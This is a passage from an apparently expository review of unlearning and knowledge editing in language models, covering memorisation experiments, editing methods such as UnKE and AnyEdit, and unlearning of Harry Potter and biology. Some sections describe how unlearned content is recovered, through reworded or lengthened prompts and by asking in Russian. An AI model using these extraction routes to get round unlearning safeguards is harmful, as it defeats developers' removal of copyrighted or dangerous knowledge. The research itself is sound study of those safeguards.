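A memorised passage would be easier to remove if the model stored it in one place and the opening words only retrieved it. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this idea with pairs of models trained from the same checkpoint of Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. One model in each pair, the control, continued training on the original data. The other received the same data, except that a new text replaced one of the examples at regular intervals. The control therefore shows roughly what the other model would have done without the new texts.

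The new texts were 100 extracts of 256 tokens each, from web pages published after the original training data ended. Huang and colleagues also made a version of each with its tokens in random order. To measure memorisation, they prompted a model with pieces of a text, 8 to 64 tokens long, and recorded the longest stretch of the continuation that it reproduced correctly.

Memorising a text took repetition. After one exposure in a batch of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could continue an ordinary text for at most about 12 tokens, and a shuffled one for about 5. The researchers also examined passages that this model seemed to have memorised although they appeared very few times in its original training data. More than half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and others were number sequences or slight variants of common texts. Either the training data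 contained the text more often than a search for exact copies showed, or the model could predict it without having memorised it.

Larger models and later checkpoints memorised longer stretches, and most models memorised ordinary text better than shuffled text. The second result suggests that models use their general knowledge of language to reproduce a passage. If they recalled each passage by a unique label instead, shuffled text should have been easier to recall because its token combinations are strange.

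The next experiment tested whether the opening words control everything that follows. While a model was reciting, Huang and colleagues replaced the residual-stream vector at one prompt token, in one layer, with a vector from a random text. If the next token changed, it had depended on the vector they replaced. Fewer tokens depended on the prompt as the recitation went on. Some tokens depended instead on nearby grammar, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. No single vector in the prompt determined the whole passage. But the test may understate the prompt's influence, because replacing one vector has no effect if another holds the same information.

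In the usual picture of a fact edit, by contrast, one key at "Tower" leads to the new city. A model can also recite a passage without being given its exact opening. The 6.9-billion-parameter model continued "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing at four Privet Drive" with the sentence about the Dursleys being "perfectly normal, thank you very much". When the prompt began "Mr and Mrs Weasley, of number four, Privet Drive", which is closer to the book, the model instead wrote that the couple were expecting their first child. It would be hard to list every opening that leads to the passage in order to block them all.

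Huang and colleagues then took the 160-million-parameter pair and copied vectors from the model that had memorised the texts into its control model, using about 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised passages. The control model had never seen the passages but already predicted about a quarter of these tokens correctly. For the remaining tokens, copying the vectors from the last layer produced the next memorised token 85 per cent of the time. But copying the vectors from any one layer almost never produced four memorised tokens in a row.

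Huang and colleagues also tested how far the two models' weights were interchangeable. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the control model used its own attention or MLP weights for that layer, even though those weights had been trained only on other text. In the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 and the attention of layers 1 and 4, the share was only about 30 per cent, and they think these components probably do store memorised information. The results therefore show extensive overlap between how the model processes memorised text and ordinary language, but they don't rule out that memorisation is partly localised.

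Another experiment suggests that memorisation depends especially on the MLP layers. When the researchers trained only the MLP weights and repeated each text once in every 10,000 examples, the model still memorised about 40 tokens on average, roughly 80 per cent of what it managed with all weights trainable. The attention it had learned from ordinary text was largely sufficient. But with one repetition in every 50,000 examples, the model could not memorise a passage when only the MLPs or only the attention was trained.

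The control model predicted a quarter of the tokens unaided, so unlearning should not reduce a model's predictions far below that share. An unlearned model that predicts far fewer has probably lost some ordinary language ability as well as the passage. The share is likely to be higher for normal prose, since the 120 passages included shuffled ones, and higher still for a model with more than 160 million parameters.

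### Recovering a passage after unlearning

Huang and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, to see whether unlearning removes a passage or only blocks one route to it. Each target was a memorised 50-token continuation that the model would recite after a particular 50-token prompt. Gradient ascent changed all the weights, sparse fine-tuning changed only the 0.1 per cent with the largest gradients, and neuron pruning switched off 0.1 per cent of the neurons.

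The researchers then wrote about 1,000 variations of each prompt. Some added up to 20 more tokens of the passage or cut tokens from the beginning of the prompt. Others replaced a word with a similar one. The table gives the average number of tokens the model still recited correctly, counting the best result from each kind of variation.

| Method | Original prompt | Prompt lengthened or cut | Similar words |
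|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the varied prompts raised the share of fully recoverable passages from 22 to 56 per cent. One of these passages was a standard notice about unpublished opinions of the California courts. After gradient ascent, the model began the notice correctly but went wrong in the middle of a rule number. When the prompt supplied the first digits of that number, the model recited the rest perfectly. As expected from the arithmetic, unlearning had damaged the model's recall at one point in the passage and left its recall of the later text intact.

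Neuron pruning resisted the varied prompts better, but the pruned model often responded with repetitive or meaningless text. When asked to continue Shakespeare's first sonnet from its third line, it produced a saying about books and travel, then began repeating it. When the prompt ran a few lines further, the model completed the sonnet's next lines correctly.

These figures compare one original prompt with the best of many attempts, so they overstate what an ordinary user would see. They are more relevant to someone trying to extract a text who can make a thousand attempts. GPT-Neo 125M is very small by current standards, and other unlearning methods may do better.

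### Writing a long text into a model

*Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite problem, inserting a new passage. Its benchmark, UnKEBench, contains 1,000 passages that contradict what models normally say, each with a question that the passage answers. One question asks about Charles Strachey's contributions to British politics and law, and the answer describes him as a Liberal Member of Parliament for Nottingham who was also a judge. After an edit with ROME, the model picked up the general subject of politics but invented the details, writing instead about Strachey's role in the Reform Act of 1832.

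Deng and colleagues' own method, UnKE, works in three steps:

1. It reads the key at the last token of the question, where the vector can include information from the whole question, instead of at the subject.
2. It searches for a vector at that position, after layer 7, that makes the entire passage probable.
3. It trains all the weights of layer 7, including attention, until the layer produces this vector. Further terms in the loss hold the layer's output steady for the earlier tokens of the question and for 20 unrelated texts.

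With the chat version of Llama 2 7B, UnKE scored 98.7 out of 100 on Rouge-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. LoRA scored 85.1 and MEMIT scored 41.0. On reworded questions, UnKE's score fell to 77.7, while LoRA's barely changed, at 85.3.

UnKE taught the model to recite the passage much better than it taught its content. The edited model could reproduce the passage almost perfectly, but it scored only 42.5 on short questions about its details. MEMIT scored 26.4 on the same questions and LoRA scored 34.5. The unedited model scored 94.6 with the passage in its prompt.

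*AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) edits at several positions instead of one. It divides the new text into chunks, usually of 40 tokens for Llama 3 8B. It first finds a vector at the end of the question that makes the first chunk probable. It then adds that chunk to the prompt and finds a vector at that chunk's last token that makes the second chunk probable, and so on. A 200-token text gives five keys and five new values, which the standard AnyEdit writes into the MLP output matrices of layers 4 to 8 with MEMIT's least-squares formula. A variant, AnyEdit*, trains a whole layer as UnKE does.

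The following table gives Rouge-L scores for Llama 3 8B. AKEW is another benchmark of long answers, and its results here are for the part based on CounterFact.

| Method | UnKEBench, original question | UnKEBench, reworded | AKEW, original question | AKEW, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.7 | 23.5 | 15.7 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 23.7 | 22.4 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| MEMIT | 30.5 | 28.7 | 32.2 | 16.1 |
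| AlphaEdit | 26.6 | 25.9 | 25.0 | 13.8 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 78.4 | 96.4 | 32.9 |
| AnyEdit | 93.0 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 46.5 |
| AnyEdit* | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 45.3 |

On UnKEBench, ROME did not bring the wording of the answers any closer to the target. UnKE and AnyEdit both did far better and were nearly equal on the original questions. UnKE changes more weights to control a single position, while AnyEdit changes the usual matrices but controls several positions. Combining the two methods gave the best results on the original questions.

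Jiang and colleagues argue that any edit based on a single token is limited in how much it can insert, which they call an efficacy barrier. UnKE's scores are evidence against a low limit, since it controls just one position and still inserts whole paragraphs, but the limit may be higher. They also collected texts of up to 458 tokens, including poems, computer code and mathematical solutions, and found that UnKE deteriorated beyond a certain length. MEMIT and AlphaEdit deteriorated sharply after about 30 tokens, whereas AnyEdit remained stable.

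MEMIT did badly on long texts, and also on texts to which the unedited model assigned very low probability, as it often does to code and mathematical derivations. A long text in familiar language may therefore be easier to insert than a short piece of unusual code.

Dividing the text lets an editor work on one chunk at a time, but the chances of success multiply. If each of five chunks has a 90 per cent chance of being reproduced perfectly, the whole passage will be perfect only 59 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues claim that their procedure also eliminates interference between the chunks, but their proof concerns the vectors at each position, and the standard method writes the changes for all the chunks into the same matrices. ROME's overlap formula suggests that edits to chunks with similar keys can still interfere with each other.

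Rewording the questions still halved AnyEdit's score on AKEW. On UnKEBench, AnyEdit with Llama unexpectedly scored higher on reworded questions than on the originals used for the edit. With Qwen2.5 7B, rewording lowered the score from 94.9 to 80.0, as expected, so the Llama figure for reworded questions may be unreliable.

Neither benchmark tests whether an edit erases memorised text, because the passages are deliberately new to the model. A model that recites a new paragraph about Strachey on request might still recite an old one when given a different opening.

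### Does equal success in every layer mean that knowledge is spread out?

Deng and colleagues designed UnKE on the assumption that knowledge is "non-local", meaning that it is stored jointly across many layers. Their evidence is that MEMIT's scores on both short facts and long passages stayed about the same whichever layers they edited. They take this to show that the number of edited layers hardly matters. But they edited five adjacent layers every time and varied only where the five began, so the experiment tested only the effect of position in the network. Similar scores at every position also do not show that the knowledge is spread out, since an edit can override an answer that other layers supply, as may have happened in Hase and colleagues' tests.

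The result also can't explain why passages are harder to edit than facts, because the scores hardly varied with position for either. The passage edits had little success at any position, so it is hard to tell from their scores which position is best. Deng and colleagues measured similarity of meaning in this experiment. On that measure, Jiang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B scored 63.2 on UnKEBench before any edit and only 76.2 after MEMIT.

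The choice of layer seems to matter for UnKE, which changes only one layer. Its Rouge-L score was 98.7 at layer 7 or 8 but fell to 85.4 at layer 10 and 63.6 at layer 12. Deng and colleagues suggest that the vectors in deeper layers already contain the old answer, which makes them harder to change.

The UnKE paper offers another experiment as evidence of non-local storage. Training all of layer 7 gave a score of 98.7, compared with 93.2 for training only its MLP weights and 90.2 for training only its attention weights. This shows that attention helps, but the MLP version still scored more than twice as high as MEMIT. Most of UnKE's advantage probably comes from reading the whole question and from training far more freely than a least-squares formula allows, neither of which requires the original knowledge to be spread over many layers.

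Huang and colleagues provide better evidence that memorised passages are distributed. The information is spread over many positions in the text, and the weights that reproduce it are also used for ordinary language.

### Separating recitation from other abilities

Recitation can sometimes be separated from a model's other abilities even when they share weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) suppressed much of a model's recitation while keeping most of its reasoning ability. They worked with directions in weight space, which are combinations of many weights, rather than looking for particular neurons or layers that hold a passage.

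The method depends on the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, the loss curves sharply in certain directions, because a slight change to the weights along them ruins the recitation, but these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, and each has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. Averaged over all the passages, each of these directions has a curvature of only 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 5 for each, has an average of 5. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore damage recitation more than general ability.

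To estimate the curvature, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each matrix W, they recorded the vectors that entered it and the gradients at its output, which show how the loss responds to changes there. The eigenvectors of the two resulting covariance matrices give a set of input directions and a set of output directions. Written in terms of these directions, W becomes a grid of coefficients, and the estimated curvature for the coefficient in row i and column j is

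λᵢ × μⱼ

where λᵢ is the eigenvalue of the output direction and μⱼ that of the input direction. The editor keeps the coefficients with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, sets the rest to zero, and converts the grid back into an ordinary matrix.

For example, let the grid be [5 2; 1 3], with output eigenvalues 3 and 1 and input eigenvalues 4 and 1. The four curvatures are 12, 3, 4 and 1, which add up to 20. To keep 60 per cent of the total curvature, the editor needs only the first coefficient, so the grid becomes [5 0; 0 0]. The editor ignores the size of each coefficient, so it removes the 3, which has the lowest curvature, even though it is the second-largest number in the grid.

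The researchers applied this edit, with a threshold of 60 per cent, to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. They compared it with two other methods. BalancedSubnet uses a forget set and a retain set to learn which individual weights to switch off. A simpler edit, based on singular values, discards the directions that contribute least to a matrix. In one test, the model had to recite 48 tokens from each passage of training data. In the other, it had to recite the last 8 tokens of famous historical quotations, which were not used to prepare any of the edits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

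| Method | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet suppressed passages like those in its forget set but left most of the quotations, while the other two edits suppressed both. The higher percentages for quotations don't necessarily mean that the model remembered them better, because 8 tokens are much easier to get right than 48. On OLMo-2 7B, the singular-value edit did about as well as the curvature edit, so those results alone don't show that curvature is the right way to find the directions. On the 1-billion-parameter version, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage on quotations, leaving 27.7 per cent compared with 39.6 for the singular-value edit.

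Both edits had side effects. The curvature edit raised perplexity by about 20 per cent and harmed some abilities much more than others. The model kept at least 95 per cent of its original score on logical reasoning tests, and 93 to 99 per cent when the prompt contained the facts needed for an answer. It kept 74 to 86 per cent when it had to recall facts from its weights, and only 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. In one problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as before and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

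Common facts survived better than rare ones. Accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent relative to the original. Facts and memorised passages therefore seem to overlap in the weights, and the facts most at risk are those that, like memorised passages, are rarely used. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about the arithmetic. The model may have memorised the sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use.

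The separation is also only partial. In layer 22, the half of the input directions with the lowest curvature responded about 23 per cent more strongly to memorised text than to other text, but none of them responded only to memorised text. The edit also suppresses recitation in general, so it would be a poor way to remove one novel while keeping the Gettysburg Address. It needs no forget set, but the researchers used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

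Merullo and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' test with shifted prompts. The shifted prompts raised the average length recited from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 10 after BalancedSubnet. These increases are smaller than the 13 to 16 tokens that Huang and colleagues found for sparse fine-tuning and gradient ascent, but they are at least as large in proportion. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the passages completely, and they expect that memorised text could resurface after further training.

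Developers can also prepare for removal before a model has memorised anything. Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, reserve certain neurons for repeated text during training, aiming to keep memorised passages separate from general language ability. This does not help remove passages from existing models. But if the separation works, the entanglement that Huang and colleagues observed results partly from how developers usually train models and is not an unavoidable effect of memorisation.

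## Why does knowledge of a whole book or subject survive the removal of its text?

A model that can no longer recite a detective novel may still be able to name the murderer, because reviews, summaries and quotations in its training data also contain parts of the plot. It may also be able to infer a missing fact from others it still has.

### A murder in three facts

Suppose a novel establishes that:

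- Clara poisoned the lighthouse keeper.
- The poisoner dropped a silver thimble on the stairs.
- The thimble belonged to Clara.

An online plot summary gives the first fact, a review mentions the second, and a fan site quotes the sentence that contains the third. Removing all of the novel's own text therefore leaves all three facts in place. To remove them, the developer would also have to include the summary, the review and the fan site in the forget set, and may not know that they exist.

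Suppose the developer deletes the first fact completely, whichever source it came from. The other two still imply it. To keep the secret, the developer must also delete the fact that the thimble was dropped or the fact of who owns it, and either may follow from something else, such as a scene in which Clara searches for her sewing things. The list of deletions grows to include more and more facts that are harmless by themselves.

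The multi-step tests of single edits showed that a model won't necessarily draw the conclusion itself, but a user can ask about the thimble and its owner separately and combine the answers. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Gradient Routing* that a model trained without any text on biological weapons might still learn enough from general biology to help build one, and that filtering out general biology too would make the model useless for that subject. They did not measure how often a model can infer what its developers have left out.

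### The attempt to remove Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made an early attempt to remove a whole fictional world from the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They decided against gradient ascent because most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If Harry introduces himself with "My name is", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly teaches the model to misuse the phrase "my name is". If the model names Ron as Harry's best friend, lowering the probability of "Ron" makes "Hermione" more likely.

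For each token, they wanted to train the model towards a "generic prediction", their estimate of what a model that had never seen the books would predict. They obtained this estimate in two ways and combined the results.

For one estimate, they trained a copy of the model further on the books. This reinforced copy gives higher scores to words connected with Harry Potter, so a rise in a word's score shows that the word should become less likely:

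generic score = original score − α × max(0, reinforced score − original score)

They set α to 5. Suppose that after "Harry Potter studies" the original model gives "magic" a score of 8 and "law" a score of 5, and the reinforced copy gives them 9 and 5. The generic score for "magic" is 8 − 5 × (9 − 8) = 3, while "law" stays at 5 and becomes the new target. The formula fails when the original model already scores an answer so high that reinforcement hardly changes the score.

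The other estimate avoids this problem by changing the text. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the books and suggested a plain replacement for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry". Eldan and Russinovich made these substitutions, ran the original model on the altered text, and used its predictions as training targets for the unaltered text. The model would learn to continue a sentence about Harry as it would continue one about Jon.

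Fine-tuning on the combined targets took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the original training. The researchers tested the model's remaining knowledge with 300 prompts based on passages from the books. Their familiarity score counted a completion that revealed details unique to the books five times as heavily as one that only brought up wizards and magic. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The largest loss on any of seven general benchmarks was 2.6 percentage points.

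Eldan and Russinovich claimed to have effectively erased the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content, but they reported some leaks. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model still named Hogwarts, though it attributed the school to a series called "Harry Hex". It also still knew "Mudblood", the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. The researchers judged that all the leaks were Wikipedia-level knowledge. They suspected the leaks came from writing about the series that their forget set didn't cover, even though they had added a million tokens of generated discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries to the 2.1 million tokens of the books.

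Eldan and Russinovich also warned that prompts might miss knowledge that a more determined search would find, and they released the model so that others could try. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that asking in Russian easily gets around the unlearning. The model then identified Harry Potter and Dumbledore as J. K. Rowling's characters and said that Snape teaches at a school of magic. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) likewise concludes that removing Harry Potter is harder than Eldan and Russinovich reported.

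The Russian answers contradict the claim of erasure, but they don't show that the method missed its formal target. Eldan and Russinovich aimed to imitate a model retrained without the books, which would still learn who Snape is from encyclopedia articles. They listed the loss of the Wikipedia article as a possible unwanted side effect. But a retrained model that could identify Snape in Russian could also do so in English. The mismatch between languages suggests that fine-tuning on English text mainly changed how the model responds to English prompts.

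The researchers considered Harry Potter an easy case in one respect, because the books are full of invented names, such as "Quidditch", that GPT-4 could list and replace. They doubted that the method would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer such names and often conveys ideas or points of view.

### A textbook as the forget set

If knowledge of a novel comes from many sources, the novel may not be the best text to unlearn from. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, compared excerpts from the Harry Potter books with textbook chapters that GPT-4o-mini wrote about them. Starting from the name of the subject, the program divided it into 10 parts and listed 20 points for each part at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD. It then wrote five chapters on each of the 800 points. The forget set was the 20,000 longest sentences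 from these 4,000 chapters.

They tested both kinds of forget set on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods, one of which was RMU. They scored each result by subtracting the average percentage fall on general tests from the percentage fall in accuracy on a quiz about the subject, then halving the difference. If quiz accuracy falls by 54 per cent and general performance by 5 per cent, the score is 24.5. The textbook chapters consistently scored higher than the excerpts. They also scored higher than simpler chapters that the program had written without first dividing up the subject.

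One likely reason is that a page of a novel may contain only dialogue and description, while a textbook sentence usually states a fact. The quiz also tests facts, so it may favour the textbook. The quiz does not measure whether the model could still recite the novels, and the books' own text might work better for that purpose. The method also depends on GPT-4o-mini already knowing the books. It could write thousands of chapters about Hogwarts but not about a novel that few people have discussed.

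Expert-selected text often worked better than generated textbooks for unlearning dangerous knowledge. On the biosecurity and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, the experts' forget sets scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons, although several of the cybersecurity differences were small.

### Testing on text that follows from the forget set

If a forget set only samples what a developer wants to remove, a test on the same sample may overstate how well the removal worked. To check this, Jia and colleagues compared each forget set with new sentences that a model could learn from it but that did not resemble it. They measured resemblance by embeddings, in this case the averages of the vectors in the model's last layer. Two sentences can have distant embeddings and still depend on the same knowledge.

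Their procedure, Proximal Surrogate Generation, builds these derived sentences from the forget set and the model as it was before unlearning:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the forget set.
2. Have the original model continue a sentence from the forget set.
3. Search for changes to the new sentence that move its embedding away from those of the forget set.
4. Rephrase the result in fluent language, favouring words that the fine-tuned copy finds likely.
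5. Repeat the search and the rephrasing several times.
6. Keep the sentence only if it passes three checks.

Fine-tuning on the forget set must have made the sentence more likely, by at least as much as it did for the lowest quarter of the forget set's own sentences. This increase is the evidence that the sentence draws on the forget set. The sentence must also be about as fluent as the forget set, and its average distance from its 100 nearest neighbours in that set must be at least 1.5 times the usual distance. Jia and colleagues kept 100 such sentences for each test.

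The experiments used Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B. The forget sets were the unnamed fantasy novel, a collection of toxic online comments, and the biology texts from WMDP. Unlearning each set from each model, once with NPO and once with RMU, gave 18 unlearned models.

They then applied seven metrics of unlearning. One is the likelihood of a sentence, and three are scores that researchers normally use to guess whether a text was in the training data. Another tests whether an optimised prompt can make the model reproduce the sentence. For the last two, they measured the sentence's likelihood after partly reversing the weight change, and when reading the prediction from an earlier layer.

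Jia and colleagues counted a metric as inconsistent when its averages on the forget set and the derived sentences differed by more than half a standard deviation. For example, if a metric has a standard deviation of 0.2, averages of 0.30 and 0.42 differ by 0.6 standard deviations, so the metric is inconsistent. They found inconsistency in 77 of the 126 combinations of metric and unlearned model, or 61.1 per cent.

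| Forget set | Inconsistent, out of 42 | Derived sentences look less forgotten | Derived sentences look more forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| WMDP biology | 22 | 15 | 7 |

The problem was much more common for the novel than for the other two. In nine cases the difference was reversed, so the derived sentences appeared more thoroughly forgotten than the forget set by this metric. Repeating one of the experiments on the novel with four random seeds gave consistent results.

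The procedure searches for sentences on which the metrics are likely to disagree, so the 61.1 per cent does not estimate how often they would mislead someone who tested ordinary related text. Requiring a greater distance from the forget set generally made the disagreement larger. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, saying that they designed the procedure to find counterexamples and that one is enough to show that a metric can fail. The derived sentences do seem related to their sources. In one check on the novel, 87 per cent of them fell within its five largest topics, judged by the words they used.

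A correct score would match that of a model trained without the novel. Suppose an unlearned model gives the words of a fan-fiction story an average probability of 30 per cent. If a model trained without the novel would also give them 30 per cent, unlearning has removed everything the novel contributed, but if it would give them only 10 per cent, a good deal remains. Jia and colleagues trained no such reference model, so their results show that the metrics conflict but not how much knowledge survived.

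The researchers ruled out this comparison because retraining a large model costs too much, but it might have been affordable for the novel. The book came out after Llama 3's training data ended, and the model learned it only through the researchers' own fine-tuning. They could have made a reference model by fine-tuning the original Llama again without that book.

Their opening experiment, which used real fan fiction, shows most clearly why a reference model is needed. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on 12 novels and the fan fiction based on them, then unlearned one novel with NPO. The less a fan-fiction sentence resembled the novel, the less forgotten it looked. But the model had trained directly on the fan fiction, and nobody had tried to unlearn it. The metric was designed to detect training data, so its result may have been correct. A model retrained without the novel would also have known the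 fan fiction.

### Deleting hundreds of thousands of facts

A developer could instead skip the texts and delete the facts themselves. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, make the best case for doing this by editing MLP layers. Their largest test set contains 332,036 subject-relation-object facts from Wikipedia. MEMIT can delete such a fact by making the marker that ends a text the new answer. Wang and colleagues argue that adding so many new answers may disturb the model's other abilities, so they look for a change that disrupts the old answers without choosing replacements:

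maximise ‖ΔK_w‖² subject to ‖ΔK‖² ≤ β‖K‖²

Here Δ is the matrix to add to the MLP output matrix, the columns of K_w are the keys of the facts to delete, and the columns of K are keys from ordinary text. The constant β limits how much Δ can disturb the model's processing of ordinary text. For a fact such as "ChatGPT is developed by OpenAI", the key comes from the word "by" instead of the subject, "ChatGPT".

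When there is only one fact to delete, the best Δ is a column multiplied by the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where k is the fact's key and C is KKᵀ. ROME's edit has the same row, so both methods select a fact in the same way, and how much they disturb other facts depends on the same key overlap. They differ in the column, which leads to the new answer in ROME but can point in any direction here.

When there are many facts, the formula can miss some of them because it counts only the total disruption. Suppose the keys of two facts are (1, 0) and (0, 2), ordinary text uses both directions equally, and the limit allows a squared change of 1. Putting the whole change into the second direction gives the highest total, 4, but leaves the first fact untouched. Dividing the squared change equally between the two directions gives 2.5. Wang and colleagues report that random starting points often led to poor solutions,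 so they start from MEMIT's edit, which already targets every fact on the list. After editing each layer, they check which facts the model still recalls and target only those in the next layer.

They report that the method removed the listed facts more thoroughly than the alternatives and kept the model's reasoning ability to a reasonable extent. They use "reasoning" to mean tasks that need no knowledge of a subject, such as answering from a given passage or deducing a > c from a > b and b > c.

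This ability is clearly worth keeping, but it also lets a model infer a deleted fact. If the list includes Clara's crime but not the thimble, a model that reasons as well as before can still identify her. To prevent this, the list would have to include every set of facts that points to the secret. Most texts also don't come with a list. In its conclusion, *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* notes that removing knowledge might be harder when it is in plain text rather than in these three-part facts. For a novel, someone would first have to decide which facts it contains.

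### Keeping a subject separate during training

Redundancy and inference would make a subject hard to remove even if every fact had its own weights. Sharing weights with other content may be a further obstacle. Developers can test this by training a model to keep a subject separate from the start, which should make the subject easier to delete if sharing is an obstacle. *Memorization Sinks* separates repeated passages in this way, and two other studies have tried the approach on whole subjects.

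Gradient routing controls which weights each training example can change. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on simple children's stories and tried to make it unlearn those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the stories. They added extra neurons to some of the layers, directed what the model learned from selected words in the forest stories into those neurons, and deleted them after training. A few steps of training on other stories then repaired some of the general damage.

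They compared gradient routing with RMU and with a model that had never trained on the labelled forest stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more knowledge of forest stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training did, and the difference persisted after retraining on 64 forest stories. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories.

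Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. Once the extra neurons help predict labelled forest stories, they also help predict unlabelled ones, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn about forests. This would help with redundancy, because a developer can't label every review and summary of a book.

Gradient routing did less well when the labels were complete. The model that had never seen the forest stories was the hardest to retrain on them. After a correction for general damage, gradient routing resisted retraining only about as well as RMU, although combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

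A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and 20 words connected with virology, such as "virus" and "DNA". The researchers directed the learning from these words into 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first harmed the model's performance slightly more on ordinary text than on virology papers. Virology became the worse affected only after the researchers briefly trained the model on ordinary text and then on two virology examples. The loss was then 0.182 above its original level on virology papers and 0.032 above it on ordinary text. A rise of 0.182 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 17 per cent lower, so the model had become worse at virology but had not lost it. The effect was almost the same when the researchers left the 20 words out of the loss calculation, so it was not limited to those words.

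Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only these weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they set the reserved weights to zero so that the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole model normally on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

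They compared the result with two models that had never seen some of the articles. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The table gives this as a percentage of the ordinary model's full training, so a low figure for biology means little of the subject is left. The last column shows how many steps each model had to be retrained, on a mixture of biology and other articles, to match the ordinary model on biology.

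| Training | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology articles left out | 5 | 93 | 110 | 325 |
| Related subjects left out too | 4 | 33 | 115 | 350 |
| Reserved weights deleted | 1 | 62 | 95 | 350 |

When the researchers instead trained a model normally and then used RMU to make it unlearn biology, it relearned the subject in only 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology text at about 260,000 per step. The model with deleted weights needed about 92 million tokens, around two thirds of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the whole Wikipedia dataset. This is what one would expect of a model that has to learn the subject almost from nothing.

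That may be roughly what happened. Even before the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model with 15 per cent of the training. It had so few weights for the subject that it never learned much. The 350 steps are therefore better evidence that reserving weights can keep a subject out of a model than that it lets researchers remove a subject the model has learned.

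In a looser setting, which provides a better test, Shilov and colleagues reserved 256 neurons in each layer and let the biology articles also change the MLP output matrices and the embeddings, the vectors that represent the model's input tokens. Before deletion, this model was as good at biology as an ordinary one with 70 per cent of the training. Afterwards, it was only as good as one with 12 per cent. Most of what it had learned about biology therefore depended on the reserved weights, which supports the idea that sharing weights is an obstacle to unlearning. The relearning figures come from the stricter setting, so they don't show how quickly the model would relearn biology in this one.

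Giving biology its own weights did not separate it cleanly from related subjects. In the stricter setting, the model trained on all the medicine, chemistry and environment articles but reached only 62 per cent, compared with 93 for the model that had skipped biology. Some of what it needed for those subjects was probably stored in the reserved weights and lost when they were removed.

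## Can an author's style be unlearned?

A reader could write out the plot of a novel as a list of facts, but not the author's style. A style is a small, steady shift in the choice of words and sentence patterns. Hemingway wrote shorter sentences than most novelists and used fewer adjectives, yet almost any one of his sentences could have come from somebody else. Readers can recognize the style only when the same preferences recur over many sentences.

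To find out whether a model has lost a style, a researcher has to detect this faint pattern in free writing and know how the model would have written if it had never read the author. The most direct evidence comes from a study of a small model and a group of Dutch authors. Unlearning removed most of the model's resemblance to the authors' texts, but much of that resemblance had been plain copying.

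### Three ways to measure a style

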